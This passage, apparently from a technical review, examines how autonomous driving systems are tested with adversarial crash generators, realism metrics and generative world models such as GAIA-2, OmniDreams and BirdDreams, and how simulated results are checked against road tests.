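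The formula assumes that the other car holds its speed. If that car brakes at 3 m/s² after cutting in, the tested car must brake 3 m/s² harder, which means 5.5 m/s² for the 20 m gap with no reaction time. This applies as long as the other car is still moving when their speeds match. The formula also ignores steering, which might avoid a crash that braking cannot. It covers only the time after the gap appears, but a careful driver who had seen the other car edging towards the lane might already have slowed down.

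*ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into the path of a recorded car and marks a crash as unavoidable if constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could not prevent it. Unavoidable crashes appeared only at the shortest look-ahead time, 0.5 seconds, where they made up 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in another.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use two language models to generate crashes in CARLA and report how many were avoidable. They check the last two seconds before impact. A crash counts as avoidable if at any moment the tested car had 5 m of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded

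*v*² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m

where *v* is now the car's own speed, because the formula assumes a complete stop. Averaged over two setups with different speed policies for the tested car, the collision rate was 90.8%, but only 60% of the crashes were avoidable. The avoidable share was 40% in one setup and 80% in the other.

This test is lenient because it allows no reaction time. Taken literally, it could count a crash as avoidable even if the opponent cut in only half a second before impact, because the road may have been clear a second earlier. Ghazal and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristics and the result as weak evidence of a fault that developers could correct.

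### When more crashes make a worse test

Suppose one generator causes 90 crashes in 100 runs, of which 27 were avoidable, and another causes 50, of which 45 were avoidable. The second gives developers more failures to fix, despite its lower collision rate. Optimising only for collisions would favour the first, because the surest way to cause a crash is to make it unavoidable for the tested car.

The rule-based attack in the KG-ASG comparison hit the car on its recorded path every time, but its penalty for crossing lines was 7.7, compared with zero for KG-ASG. The figures for the other methods came from earlier papers, so Wang and colleagues caution against treating the comparison as a strict ranking.

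Researchers often address this concern by scoring realism. AnchorDrive and KG-ASG use the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average difference between real and generated values after each set is sorted and the values are paired in order. If three real cars drive at 28, 30 and 32 m/s and three generated ones at 29, 30 and 37 m/s, the distance is (1 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 2 m/s. AnchorDrive averages the distances for speed and acceleration and scores 1.15. LD-Scene is closer to real traffic, at 0.72, and LLMscenario is much further away, at 7.64.

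Such a score ignores context. Real drivers sometimes brake at 6 m/s², so an opponent that brakes that hard on an empty road may not affect the score much. The results can also depend on which quantity researchers choose. KG-ASG's speeds were far closer to real traffic than those of CAT, an older attack method (a distance of 0.89 compared with 7.23), but its accelerations were further away (2.22 compared with 1.56).

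Limits on acceleration are a more direct check, but only if the system enforces them. KG-ASG's headline collision rate of 92.6% matches that of the version that enforced traffic rules but not physical limits, which had an acceleration violation rate of 89.8%. With both checks on, the collision rate was still 92.4% and the violation rate fell to 13%. The violation rate should have been zero if the limits worked as the strict filter the paper describes.

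TrafficAlign's evidence of realism is weaker. Tu and colleagues plotted vector representations of scenario descriptions, and the fine-tuned model's descriptions overlapped with descriptions of real scenarios. But the model had learned from machine-written descriptions of video frames, so the overlap may partly reflect a shared writing style. The plot also doesn't show how the vehicles move after the search picks the hardest variations.

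Fault attribution depends instead on whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the "careful and competent" driver described in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping as their standard. They replay each crash with a computer model of that driver in place of the ADS. If the model avoids the crash, they consider the ADS at fault.

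Their generator combines a diffusion model with further training in simulation. The tested planner was at fault in 88.7% of the crashes it generated, about twice the share for the best outside method. Crashes from Strive, one of the methods that LD-Scene outperformed on collision rate, were rarely the planner's fault by any standard, which collision rates alone would not show.

The share of crashes blamed on the planner still depends on which model of a competent driver is used. It fell to 79.7% with a Japanese version and rose to 97.1% with a third set of rules. The planner was at fault under all three in 73.8% of crashes. In recordings from roundabouts, the share under the main model was only 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a reference driver who responds mainly by braking has fewer ways to escape a conflict on a curve.

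Other groups limit the opponent while generating the scenario, so that they have fewer crashes to discard afterwards. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) calculates the situations from which the tested car can still escape and trains the opponent to keep the car within them. *SaFeR* (2026) also requires the opponent's moves to be likely under a model of real traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026) targets the narrow range of scenarios that are physically solvable but that the tested system still fails, which make the most informative tests.

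*RiskStage* (2026) keeps a scenario only if the car would crash on its recorded path and the software can find a way to avoid the crash. The avoiding manoeuvre may combine braking, accelerating and moving sideways, but it must not begin before the opponent starts its manoeuvre or cause another collision. This check accounts for steering, which the simple braking formula leaves out. The software tries only a limited set of responses, so it may discard some scenarios in which a better driver could avoid a crash.

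Simple bans are easier to apply but less precise. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) prompts the language model not to write scenarios in which another vehicle rear-ends the tested car or the two meet head-on. This removes many crashes that the tested car could not have prevented, but also rear-end crashes that an ADS provokes by braking for no reason and head-on conflicts in which it had time to steer away.

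## Generating camera and lidar data

A program that generates a dangerous cut-in outputs only the vehicles' positions and speeds. These are enough to test a planner alone, but to test an end-to-end ADS, the simulator must also generate the camera images and lidar returns that the car's sensors would have recorded at each moment.

Four cameras with 704 × 1,280 pixels each, running at 30 frames a second, produce about 108 million pixels a second. The simulated images also have to be consistent with one another and with the lidar data. When a van moves from the left camera's view into the front camera's, it has to keep the same colour and shape, and the lidar has to place it at the distance implied by its size in the image. An ADS may pass a test that it would fail on the road if the simulated images are clearer than real ones, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to its driving if they contain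 flaws that no real camera produces.

### Rendering, reconstruction and generation

CARLA and similar simulators use a game engine, which draws the scene from 3D models made by artists. The engine stores the position of every object, so the simulator can detect collisions, calculate time to collision and trace laser beams through the same scene that the cameras record. However, the images look artificial and the choice of surroundings is limited. Adding a new condition to such a simulator also takes specialist knowledge and a lot of development work, according to *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

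Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images. The simulator can then show the street from a slightly different position. The new images look very much like the originals close to the recorded path, but further away the simulator has to render surfaces that no camera recorded, and the images become blurred or show ghost images and holes. Walking pedestrians are also difficult to reconstruct because their shape changes as they move.

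A world model can start from a single image and generate the rest from what it has learned from other videos. It can therefore show a street that nobody recorded, or a known street in a storm, but it can also generate false details.

Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, compared the last two methods. They took paths that driving systems had followed in closed-loop tests and replayed each one in NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator, NuRec, and in its world model, OmniDreams. They scored the videos by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which uses features extracted by a pretrained network to measure how much generated videos differ from real ones, so lower scores are better. The two simulators scored about the same near the recorded path, but NuRec's score rose sharply as the car moved away from it, while OmniDreams' score was much more stable. However, FVD measures how closely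 videos resemble real driving in general, so an invented shopfront may score as well as the true one, which is a drawback for testers recreating an incident on a particular street.

| | Game engine | Reconstruction | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 3D models | Recordings of the street, usually from several cameras | An image, a layout or a text description |
| New weather or objects | Someone has to build them | Hard to add | The tester edits the text, layout or first image |
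| View far from a recorded path | Reliable anywhere on the map | Blur, ghosts and holes | Plausible but partly invented |
| Positions of other vehicles | Exact | Taken from the recording | Supplied by a simulator, or estimated from the output |
| Computing during the test | Moderate | Moderate, after separate preparation of each scene | High |

Developers can also combine these methods. Basant and colleagues trained a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images. Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models to repaint images rendered by a game engine.

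### How a diffusion model produces video

Driving world models usually work on compressed video. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Wayve model whose encoder compresses 24 frames into a block of numbers 384 times smaller. A diffusion model generates such blocks, and a decoder turns them into frames.

In training, a program mixes each compressed video *x* with random noise ε:

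*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x* + *t*ε

The noise level *t* runs from 0, which leaves the video clean, to 1, which leaves only noise. The network receives *x*ₜ, *t* and the conditions *c*, which include everything the tester wants to specify about the scene. It learns to predict the direction from the video to the noise, *v* = ε − *x*, by minimising

E‖*u*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − *v*‖²

where *u* is the network's prediction and E stands for the average over training examples. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step Δ in the opposite direction:

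*x*ₜ₋Δ = *x*ₜ − Δ · *u*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*)

Suppose one number in the compressed video is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and *t* is 0.75. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A perfect prediction of the direction would recover the video in one step, since −0.1 − 0.75 × (−1.2) = 0.8. But many videos could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the network's first prediction is roughly their average, so it needs several steps to produce one of them. GAIA-2 takes 50 steps. OmniDreams takes only two, because its developers trained it further to match the output of a slower model.

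This straight-line mixture is called rectified flow. Earlier diffusion models worked on the same principle but used weights whose squares add up to one.

### Conditioning on the road, the text and the car's actions

For OmniDreams, a program draws the road layout as each camera would see it, with lines for lanes and crossings and shaded boxes for vehicles and pedestrians. The network receives this drawing and the noisy video. GAIA-2 instead receives the position, size, direction and type of each road user as numbers.

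Text mainly controls the weather, lighting and general surroundings. Basant and colleagues had a VLM write captions of about 40 to 200 words for OmniDreams' training videos, so the model accepts both short and long descriptions. GAIA-2 has fixed labels for attributes such as country, weather and number of lanes, and also accepts free text through CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space.

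The car's actions determine how the view changes. GAIA-2 takes the car's speed and the curvature of its path as inputs. OmniDreams receives the car's motion through the drawing, in which all the lines and boxes shift when the car moves.

The model generates any details the tester doesn't specify, and it may fit them too closely to the car's actions. When Russell and colleagues specified a car starting from rest, GAIA-2 generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. In a test, this could hide a violation. If an ADS pulled away at a red light, the model might turn the light green, because cars in its training videos usually start on green. Testers can guard against this by specifying the state of the light, which both GAIA-2 and Waymo's world model allow.

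### Rolling the frames forward

OmniDreams runs in a loop with AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator. The ADS plans a path for the next fraction of a second, while a recording or a traffic model supplies the movements of other road users. A program draws the layout for each frame in that period, and OmniDreams turns the drawings into a short video clip that continues from the previous frames. The ADS receives the new frames and plans again.

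The paths must stay fixed until the chunk is finished. With four cameras, a chunk has 16 frames and lasts 533 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. If a car cuts in 20 m ahead and the closing speed is 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by 4.3 m in that time. The usual test of Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's research driving system, allows ten plans a second, but Basant and colleagues limited every driving system to one new plan per chunk when they compared simulators. A late reaction in such a test may therefore be partly caused by the simulator.

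GAIA-2 also extends its videos by using its latest output as context for the next part. Russell and colleagues demonstrate this with speeds and steering that they chose, not with an ADS in control.

### What four world models offer

| | GAIA-2 | Waymo World Model | OmniDreams | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | Wayve, March 2025 | Waymo, February 2026 | NVIDIA, June 2026 | NVIDIA and KAIST, November 2026 |
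| Output | Up to five cameras | Cameras and lidar | One or four cameras in the published tests | One camera and a top-down view |
| Size | 8.4 billion weights | Not published | 2 billion weights | About 4 billion weights |
| Speed | Not reported | Real time for an efficient version, without figures | 68 frames a second for one camera, 105 for each of four | Not reported |
| Length of video | Extendable, no tested limit | "Long", without figures | Several minutes; quality measured over 20 seconds | Not reported |
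| Other traffic | Follows the tester's boxes or the model's own prediction | Follows the tester's layout or the model's own prediction | Follows paths from a recording or traffic model | Can react to the car |

GAIA-2 was trained on about 25 million two-second clips (some 14,000 hours) of driving in Britain, the United States and Germany. During training, Russell and colleagues regularly generated 1,024 samples and measured how closely they resembled real driving in appearance and movement. They also measured how well the vehicles in the video overlapped with the boxes given to the model. All the scores improved as training continued. But they cover only one model during its training, so they do not show whether GAIA-2 is better than its competitors or accurate enough for testing. Wayve has since released GAIA-3 and, in August 2026, GAIA-4, which adds optional traffic that reacts to the tested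 car.

Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar scans that match those from the sensors on its own cars. Engineers can control a scene through the car's actions, the layout or a text description. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

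The announcement contains no benchmark results and does not report how often the model follows a layout, how accurate the lidar distances are or whether the Waymo Driver failed in any of the generated scenes. The demonstrations show that the model can produce a convincing flood, but engineers also need to know whether the water reflects laser light as real water does. Google DeepMind has since released a successor to Genie 3, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes the new model's physics as more advanced.

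OmniDreams has the most detailed speed measurements. With one camera, it generates eight frames in 118 milliseconds on a single GB300, one of NVIDIA's most powerful processors. Four cameras need more hardware:

| Number of GB300 processors | Time for a 16-frame chunk | Frames a second per camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,289 ms | 12 |
| 4 | 330 ms | 48 |
| 8 | 209 ms | 74 |
| 16 | 151 ms | 105 |

Four processors are enough for real time, which requires 30 frames a second. But the speeds above depend partly on a simpler decoder that lowers image quality. With it, FVD worsens from a best of 24.8 to 45.4, and a separate program detects vehicles in the images slightly less reliably. NVIDIA writes on its project page that making the model fast did not reduce its quality, which is true of the diffusion model but not of the set-up with the simpler decoder.

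Basant and colleagues also tested whether the choice of simulator changes how driving systems rank. They ran four systems through 501 scenes in both NuRec and OmniDreams, and the order from fewest to most incidents was the same in both. Three of the four systems were Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, two cameras and one camera, so most of the order was easy to predict. They also counted incidents only while the car was within 4 m of its recorded path, where NuRec works best. The agreement between the simulators is encouraging, but it does not show that either one matches results on the road.

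*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of OmniDreams that needs no layout and adds a second diffusion model, which generates a simple top-down view of the road and vehicles alongside the camera video. The two models exchange information at every denoising step. The top-down view may show a vehicle that is hidden behind another in the camera image, and its scale is the same everywhere. It covers a square about 69 m wide with the car in the middle, so it extends only about 35 m ahead, a distance that a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway covers in little more than a second.

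The top-down view also shows the other vehicles' positions, which a program could use to calculate time to collision (TTC). With camera video alone, the program would first have to estimate the distances.

Other companies are building similar tools. In early November, Baidu unveiled an interactive world model for training and testing vehicles, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in simulated environments* (2026). Later that month, the carmaker XPENG added a virtual city and real-time simulation to its own model, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Upgrades X-World With Virtual City and Real-Time Simulation* (2026).

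### Repainting the images of an existing simulator

Baresi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that generated images can expose failures in a driving system. They altered only the camera images, leaving the simulator's roads, vehicles and physics unchanged. At each step, their software changed the weather, season, time of day or surroundings in the image and passed the result to the ADS. The simulator then carried out the ADS's steering command on the original road.

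Researchers have compared three ways of changing an image. Instruction editing changes the whole image in response to a request such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a second pass over the whole image so that the old and new parts fit together better.

An automatic check compared the outline of the road before and after the change and rejected images that scored below 0.9 out of 1. The researchers then tested four lane-keeping systems in nine conditions with each method, or 108 runs in total, in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. Adding up their detailed results shows where the failures came from:

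| Method | Images rejected as invalid | Failures in 36 runs | Time to change one image | Length of a test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | About 48% | 411 | 0.9 s | 77 minutes |
| Inpainting | Under 1% | 97 | 1.2 s | 53 minutes |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 | 2.2 s | 74 minutes |

A run without changes took 15.7 minutes. Instruction editing was the quickest method per image, but its runs were the longest because the software had to replace so many invalid images. If each image takes 0.9 seconds and 48% are invalid, each usable image takes 0.9 / 0.52 = 1.7 seconds on average.

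The 600 failures, in which a car left its lane or hit something, are about 20 times the 31 that the researchers found with the simulator's own weather and lighting. This compares totals, not rates, and the simulator has only a few built-in conditions. More than two-thirds of the 600 came from instruction editing, which human judges rated the least realistic method, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the driving systems. The roughly 190 failures from the other two methods are stronger evidence, although many of them may have the same cause.

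The automatic check also made mistakes. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs of original and changed images. The check had accepted 51 of the changed images, and people judged three of these (6%) invalid. The paper's error rate is 3% because it counts those three as a share of all 87 pairs. People also judged 16 of the 36 rejected images valid, so the true share of invalid images from instruction editing may be well below 48%.

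To save time, the researchers trained a smaller network for each condition to imitate the diffusion model. The smaller network changed an image in 12 milliseconds and lengthened the test run by only 2%. Training 36 of these networks took more than 150 GPU hours, or about four hours each, but each has to be trained only once.

A smaller experiment with CARLA tested InterFuser, an end-to-end system that uses three cameras and lidar. In ten city scenarios, InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles with the original images. With the changed images, it ran 25 red lights and had three collisions. The smaller network made a run 20% longer, while the full diffusion models made it 9 to 29 times as long.

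The automatic check behind the red-light result compared the outlines of traffic lights but not their colours. If the network had turned a red light green or grey, the image could still have passed, and the test would have counted the network's error as a failure of InterFuser. A tester should view the images from those 25 cases before reporting a fault in the ADS.

### Objects that vanish or change

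OmniDreams generates each frame by referring directly to only the first frame and about the last second of video. If a lorry hides a cyclist for three seconds, the model depends mainly on the layout to redraw the cyclist. The layout shows a box but no clothing, so the cyclist may reappear in a different jacket. In GAIA-2, the boxes do not even specify whether vehicles in consecutive frames are the same vehicle.

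Seo and colleagues found such faults in a version of OmniDreams that received the road layout but not the other vehicles' paths. In one example, a red car seems to switch sides relative to the oncoming traffic. The researchers showed 25 people pairs of videos from this model and BirdDreams, with the same starting image, road and car movements. In 375 comparisons, people found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams 57% of the time and in the OmniDreams version 24% of the time. They then marked what was wrong with the video they had not chosen:

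| Fault | OmniDreams version, share of all comparisons | BirdDreams, share of all comparisons | OmniDreams version, share of those it lost | BirdDreams, share of those it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, including vehicles that vanish | 27% | 9% | 47% | 38% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% | 42% | 25% |
| No suitable reaction to other vehicles | 19% | 11% | 33% | 46% |

The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show a different pattern from the first two. BirdDreams has fewer marks for missing reactions partly because it lost fewer comparisons, but missing reactions were its most common fault when it lost. The winning videos may also have had unrecorded faults, since nobody had to mark them.

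### Drift in long videos

Each new chunk builds on earlier output, so small errors accumulate. Colours shift, lane markings bend and distant buildings lose their shape. Basant and colleagues measured this by dividing 20-second videos into four parts and calculating FVD for each:

| Part of the video | Original training | Further training with a longer-context model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 s | 109 | 96 |
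| 5–10 s | 183 | 151 |
| 10–15 s | 258 | 203 |
| 15–20 s | 409 | 268 |

The further training helped, but FVD still nearly tripled within 20 seconds. NVIDIA describes videos of several minutes as free of "obvious visual collapse", a much weaker standard than an ADS may need. A tester can check for drift by running the same event early and late in a video. If the ADS brakes for a pedestrian after five seconds but not after 60, the cause may be degraded images.

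### Layouts that the video does not follow

A model may draw a car half a lane away from its box in the layout or leave out a distant one. The simulator will then calculate TTC for a situation that differs from the one shown to the ADS. To look for such errors, Basant and colleagues ran vehicle and lane detectors on OmniDreams' output and compared the results with the layout. Vehicle detection reached an average precision of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall could come from the images, the detector or both, and separating their effects would require the detector's score on the matching real videos.

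The model may also move the tested car incorrectly. Seo and colleagues gave BirdDreams the paths of recorded drives and estimated the car's positions from the generated videos. On NVIDIA's clips, the estimated positions were on average 3.8 m from the correct ones, compared with 5.9 m for an OmniDreams version that generates only camera video. Some of this error may come from estimating positions from video, but 3.8 m is about the width of a lane. Without a map, BirdDreams may also generate a road that differs from the real one beyond the edge of the first image.

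Editing only the first image can also give OmniDreams contradictory information. If a tester paints a large animal into the image but adds no box for it to the layout, the animal may become distorted. Basant and colleagues reduced the problem by training another version with some of the boxes removed.

### Lidar that disagrees with the camera

A tester can use simple geometry to check whether the camera and lidar data agree. A car of width *w* at distance *d* appears *fw*/*d* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a car 1.8 m wide should be 90 pixels wide at 20 m and 72 pixels wide at 25 m. If the car is 72 pixels wide in the image but 20 m away in the lidar data, the two distances differ by 5 m. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) would be 3.1 seconds based on the camera image and 2.5 seconds based on the lidar data.

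Camera and lidar data can also disagree in less obvious ways. In the CARLA experiment, Baresi and colleagues changed the camera images but not the lidar data. They argue that the two remain consistent because the objects stay in the same places. This is reasonable for a change from summer to autumn, but their conditions also include a dust storm, and dust scatters laser light. InterFuser therefore had a clearer lidar view than it would have in a real storm, which could make the test too easy.

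GAIA-2, OmniDreams and BirdDreams do not produce lidar data. Waymo's model does, but no published measurements show how well its camera and lidar outputs match.

### Traffic that ignores the car

If other vehicles follow recorded paths, they cannot respond when the ADS does something new. Suppose the ADS brakes for a pedestrian whom the human driver had not seen. The car behind will continue at its recorded speed and hit the ADS vehicle, however realistic the images are. In NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo 1.5, collisions of any kind occurred in 6.9% of runs, and rear collisions in 5.3%. Before blaming the ADS for a rear collision, a tester should check whether the car behind could brake.

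BirdDreams can generate other vehicles' reactions to the tested car. In one example, the tested car cuts in and the vehicle behind it slows down. But the reaction varies with the random noise from which the video starts. Seo and colleagues show the same starting image and car movements leading to a collision with one noise sample and no collision with another. This is not necessarily a fault, since human drivers vary too, but it means that one run cannot show whether a manoeuvre is safe. A tester has to repeat the manoeuvre with many noise samples and report how often it ends in a crash.

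## Checking simulated tests against reality

A collision in simulation may not be the fault of the ADS. The other car may have moved in a way that no real car can, the generated images may have hidden it, or the simulated brakes may have been too weak. The same kinds of errors can also prevent a collision that would happen on a road. A tester therefore has to check whether the scenario could happen on a road, whether the ADS reacts to simulated sensor data as it would to real data, and whether results in the simulator predict results on the road.

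Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others. A simulated copy of a recorded cut-in shows an event that can happen, but its images may be so clear that the ADS brakes earlier than it did in the recorded drive. A simulator may also match everyday traffic well but simulate near-crashes inaccurately.

### Could the scenario happen?

A program can do the first part of this check with little computation by looking for vehicles that overlap, jump between time steps or accelerate harder than their tyres allow. This would catch the car that practitioners complained about, which reached 100 mph instantly. The tester then compares the scenario with recorded traffic, for example to see how often drivers change lanes into a gap that small at that speed. A scenario with no match may be impossible or just rare, and somebody has to decide which. Even a realistic crash may have been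 unavoidable for the ADS, since real drivers also cause crashes that nobody else can avoid.

Language models might take over some of that judgement. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this. They took 64 scenarios, each with one other vehicle, from DeepScenario, an open collection. A learning program had generated the collection in a simulator under realism constraints. They made 512 variants by raising or lowering the other vehicle's position, rotation, velocity or angular velocity by 1%, and replayed every variant to confirm that it still looked realistic. Each language model received the coordinates and speeds as text and judged the realism of every scenario ten times.

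In a follow-up, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, repeated the experiment with newer models and the same source scenarios:

| Model | Year of study | Judgements of "realistic" | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 79.5% | 12.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2024 | 65.7% | 9.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 2024 | 47.0% | 5.60 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 61.27% | 10.74 |
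| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 79.73% | 12.37 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2025 | 73.64% | 12.90 |

The robustness score compares how many times a model rates an original and one of its variants as "realistic". It is the average of the two counts plus the smaller count, minus the difference between them. If a model rates the original as realistic ten times and the variant eight times, the score is 9 + 8 − 2 = 15, out of a maximum of 20.

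GPT-5 did worse than GPT-3.5 on both measures, but this does not show that it is worse at judging realism. The researchers had labelled every scenario realistic, so a model that always answered "realistic" would have scored 100% on one and 20 on the other. Neither study measured how often a model detects an impossible scenario, which is what a tester would use it for.

Some of GPT-5's rejections may also have been justified, because a 1% change in a coordinate moves a vehicle farther when it is far from the map's origin. In one published example, the other vehicle's first coordinate is −273.2, so the change would move it by 2.7 m, while a vehicle near the origin would move by a few centimetres.

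A more useful experiment would mix recorded scenarios with copies deliberately made impossible. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 scenarios, of which 800 are realistic, and the model accepts 80% of the realistic ones and 30% of the others. It would keep 640 realistic scenarios and 60 unrealistic ones, cutting the unrealistic share from 20% to 8.6%. It would also reject 160 realistic scenarios, which could include the unusual events the tester most wanted.

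Wu and colleagues suggest using the robustness score to guide a scenario generator. This would be risky until somebody has run such an experiment, because the generator might learn to produce whatever the language model rates highly.

### Does the ADS react to simulated data as it does to real data?

The most direct way to check a simulated test against reality is a paired test, in which the same version of the ADS processes real and simulated data from the same scene. The tester recreates a recorded drive in the simulator, with every vehicle in the same place and the same weather, light and camera settings. The ADS then processes both versions in open loop, and a program compares the objects it detected, the distances it estimated and the paths it planned. Running the real recording twice shows how much the ADS's output varies when the input is identical.

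The comparison has to be made case by case. Suppose 200 pairs of images each contain one pedestrian:

| | Detected in the simulated image | Missed in the simulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in the real image | 165 | 15 |
| Missed in the real image | 15 | 5 |

The ADS detects 180 of the 200 pedestrians in both the real and the simulated images, but only 5 of the 20 real misses also occur in simulation. A tester who compared only the totals would consider the simulator accurate. Engineers who worked from the simulated misses would spend most of their time on faults that do not occur with the real images, and would overlook 15 real misses.

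A difference in detection matters most when it changes the driving. If the ADS recognises a car 0.3 seconds later in the simulated images, and the closing speed is 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by another 2.4 m before the ADS can react. The pairs should therefore include plenty of difficult scenes, such as pedestrians at dusk, as well as clear daytime driving.

General video scores cannot replace this test. In *DrivingGen*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) criticise them for not capturing image features that are critical for safety. FVD, for example, compares whole sets of videos, so a missing brake light may hardly affect the score.

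Paired tests work best with a reconstruction simulator, because each scene has a recording. A world model can also recreate a recorded drive, but when it generates an event that nobody has filmed, there is no recording to compare it with. A partial solution is to stage a few such events on a test track with a soft dummy car, record them and generate the same events with the world model.

### Does the simulated world follow the car's actions?

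In closed loop, the simulator must also respond correctly to the ADS. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that this is difficult for world models because they learn from recordings of human driving, which contain few unusual actions. If the ADS under test brakes or swerves in ways that the recorded drivers rarely did, the model has to extrapolate.

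One study tested two open driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, on 400 clips. Each model received a commanded path, such as a left curve, and generated a video. A separate network then estimated from the video how the car had moved.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| A variant of FVD that is more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
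| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested duration with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos scored slightly better than Epona's on FVD, a measure of video quality, but Epona's followed the commands more closely. Two models are too few to show how video quality and command-following are related in general, but the result shows that a tester who chose a simulator by FVD could end up with the one that follows commands less closely.

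Both models did better than chance (12.5% for eight manoeuvres), but neither follows commands well enough for a precise test. The limit of 1.8 m is half the width of an American lane. In a cut-in with a TTC of 2.5 seconds, Vista would pass that limit before the cars met. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, and many safety tests depend on whether the car stops in time. The network that estimated the movements was off by 0.77 m on real clips, so it may account for a small part of the errors.

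Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model used to judge an ADS. At the first level, its videos only have to look plausible. At the second, it must respond to the car's actions. At the third, it must specify the conditions and run length for which its responses are valid, and reject tests outside them. The fourth requires a way to tell the simulator's failures from those of the ADS. A pass counts as evidence of safety only at the fifth level, where simulated results have been shown to predict real ones. The researchers measured the first two levels and the permissible length of a run. They acknowledge that reliable methods for rejecting unsuitable tests do not yet exist and that the fourth level needs real failure data, which is scarce.

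Telling a planner's failures from a world model's is a practical problem. In *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for world models, a planner drives through the generated video, and the run ends if the car hits something or leaves the road. The result counts towards the world model's grade, while a tester would use the same crash to grade the planner. Without further checks, either the planner or the world model could be at fault.

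### Do simulated results predict road results?

To check a simulator against reality, testers need road results and simulated results for the same version of the ADS. They first set the software version, the routes and the measures, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle. They then drive the routes, recreate the drives in the simulator and compare the results drive by drive. Scenes used to adjust the simulator should not count, because the simulator has already been tuned to match them.

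The comparison between simulated and real tests has to cover the actual values as well as their correlation. If every gap between cars in the simulator were exactly half the real one, the correlation would be perfect, but a rule that fails the ADS for coming within 5 m of another car would give far too many failures.

Wayve claims that early studies of its world model GAIA-3 found that simulated tests closely mirror road results. According to James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, the model has 15 billion weights and was trained on ten times as much data as GAIA-2. It can also change a scene's appearance or show it as the cameras of a different vehicle would.

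The article does not include the evidence for this claim. It gives no measure of agreement, correlation or number of tests, so it is unclear what "closely" means. The fivefold fall in rejected tests does not establish the claim either, because the article does not explain why tests were rejected. If they were rejected for flawed video, more tests are now usable, but they may still not predict what happens on the road.

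Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a British government-funded project to validate such models. According to Zenzic, the UK organisation for connected and self-driving vehicles, the project's goals are to show that simulation tools are credible for training and testing, and to develop a framework for assessing their fidelity under different conditions and driving behaviours.

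Baidu has its own world model but still relies heavily on road tests. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Baidu's engineers say that each new version of the driving model must cover more than 700,000 km with a human safety operator, without a dangerous situation, before it carries passengers. At the crash rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have about 0.8 reported crashes over that distance. The distance is therefore too short to establish a crash rate, but the drives could supply many scenes for paired tests.

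### Correcting many simulated runs with a few road tests

Besides checking a simulator, paired tests can be used to combine a few road tests with many simulated ones. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by NVIDIA, does this with control variates, an old statistical technique for reducing the random error in an average.

Let *F* be a result on the road and *G* the simulated result for the same scene. With *n* paired tests and *k* extra simulated runs, the estimate of average road performance is

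average of (*F* − β*G*) over the *n* pairs + β × average of *G* over the *k* extra runs

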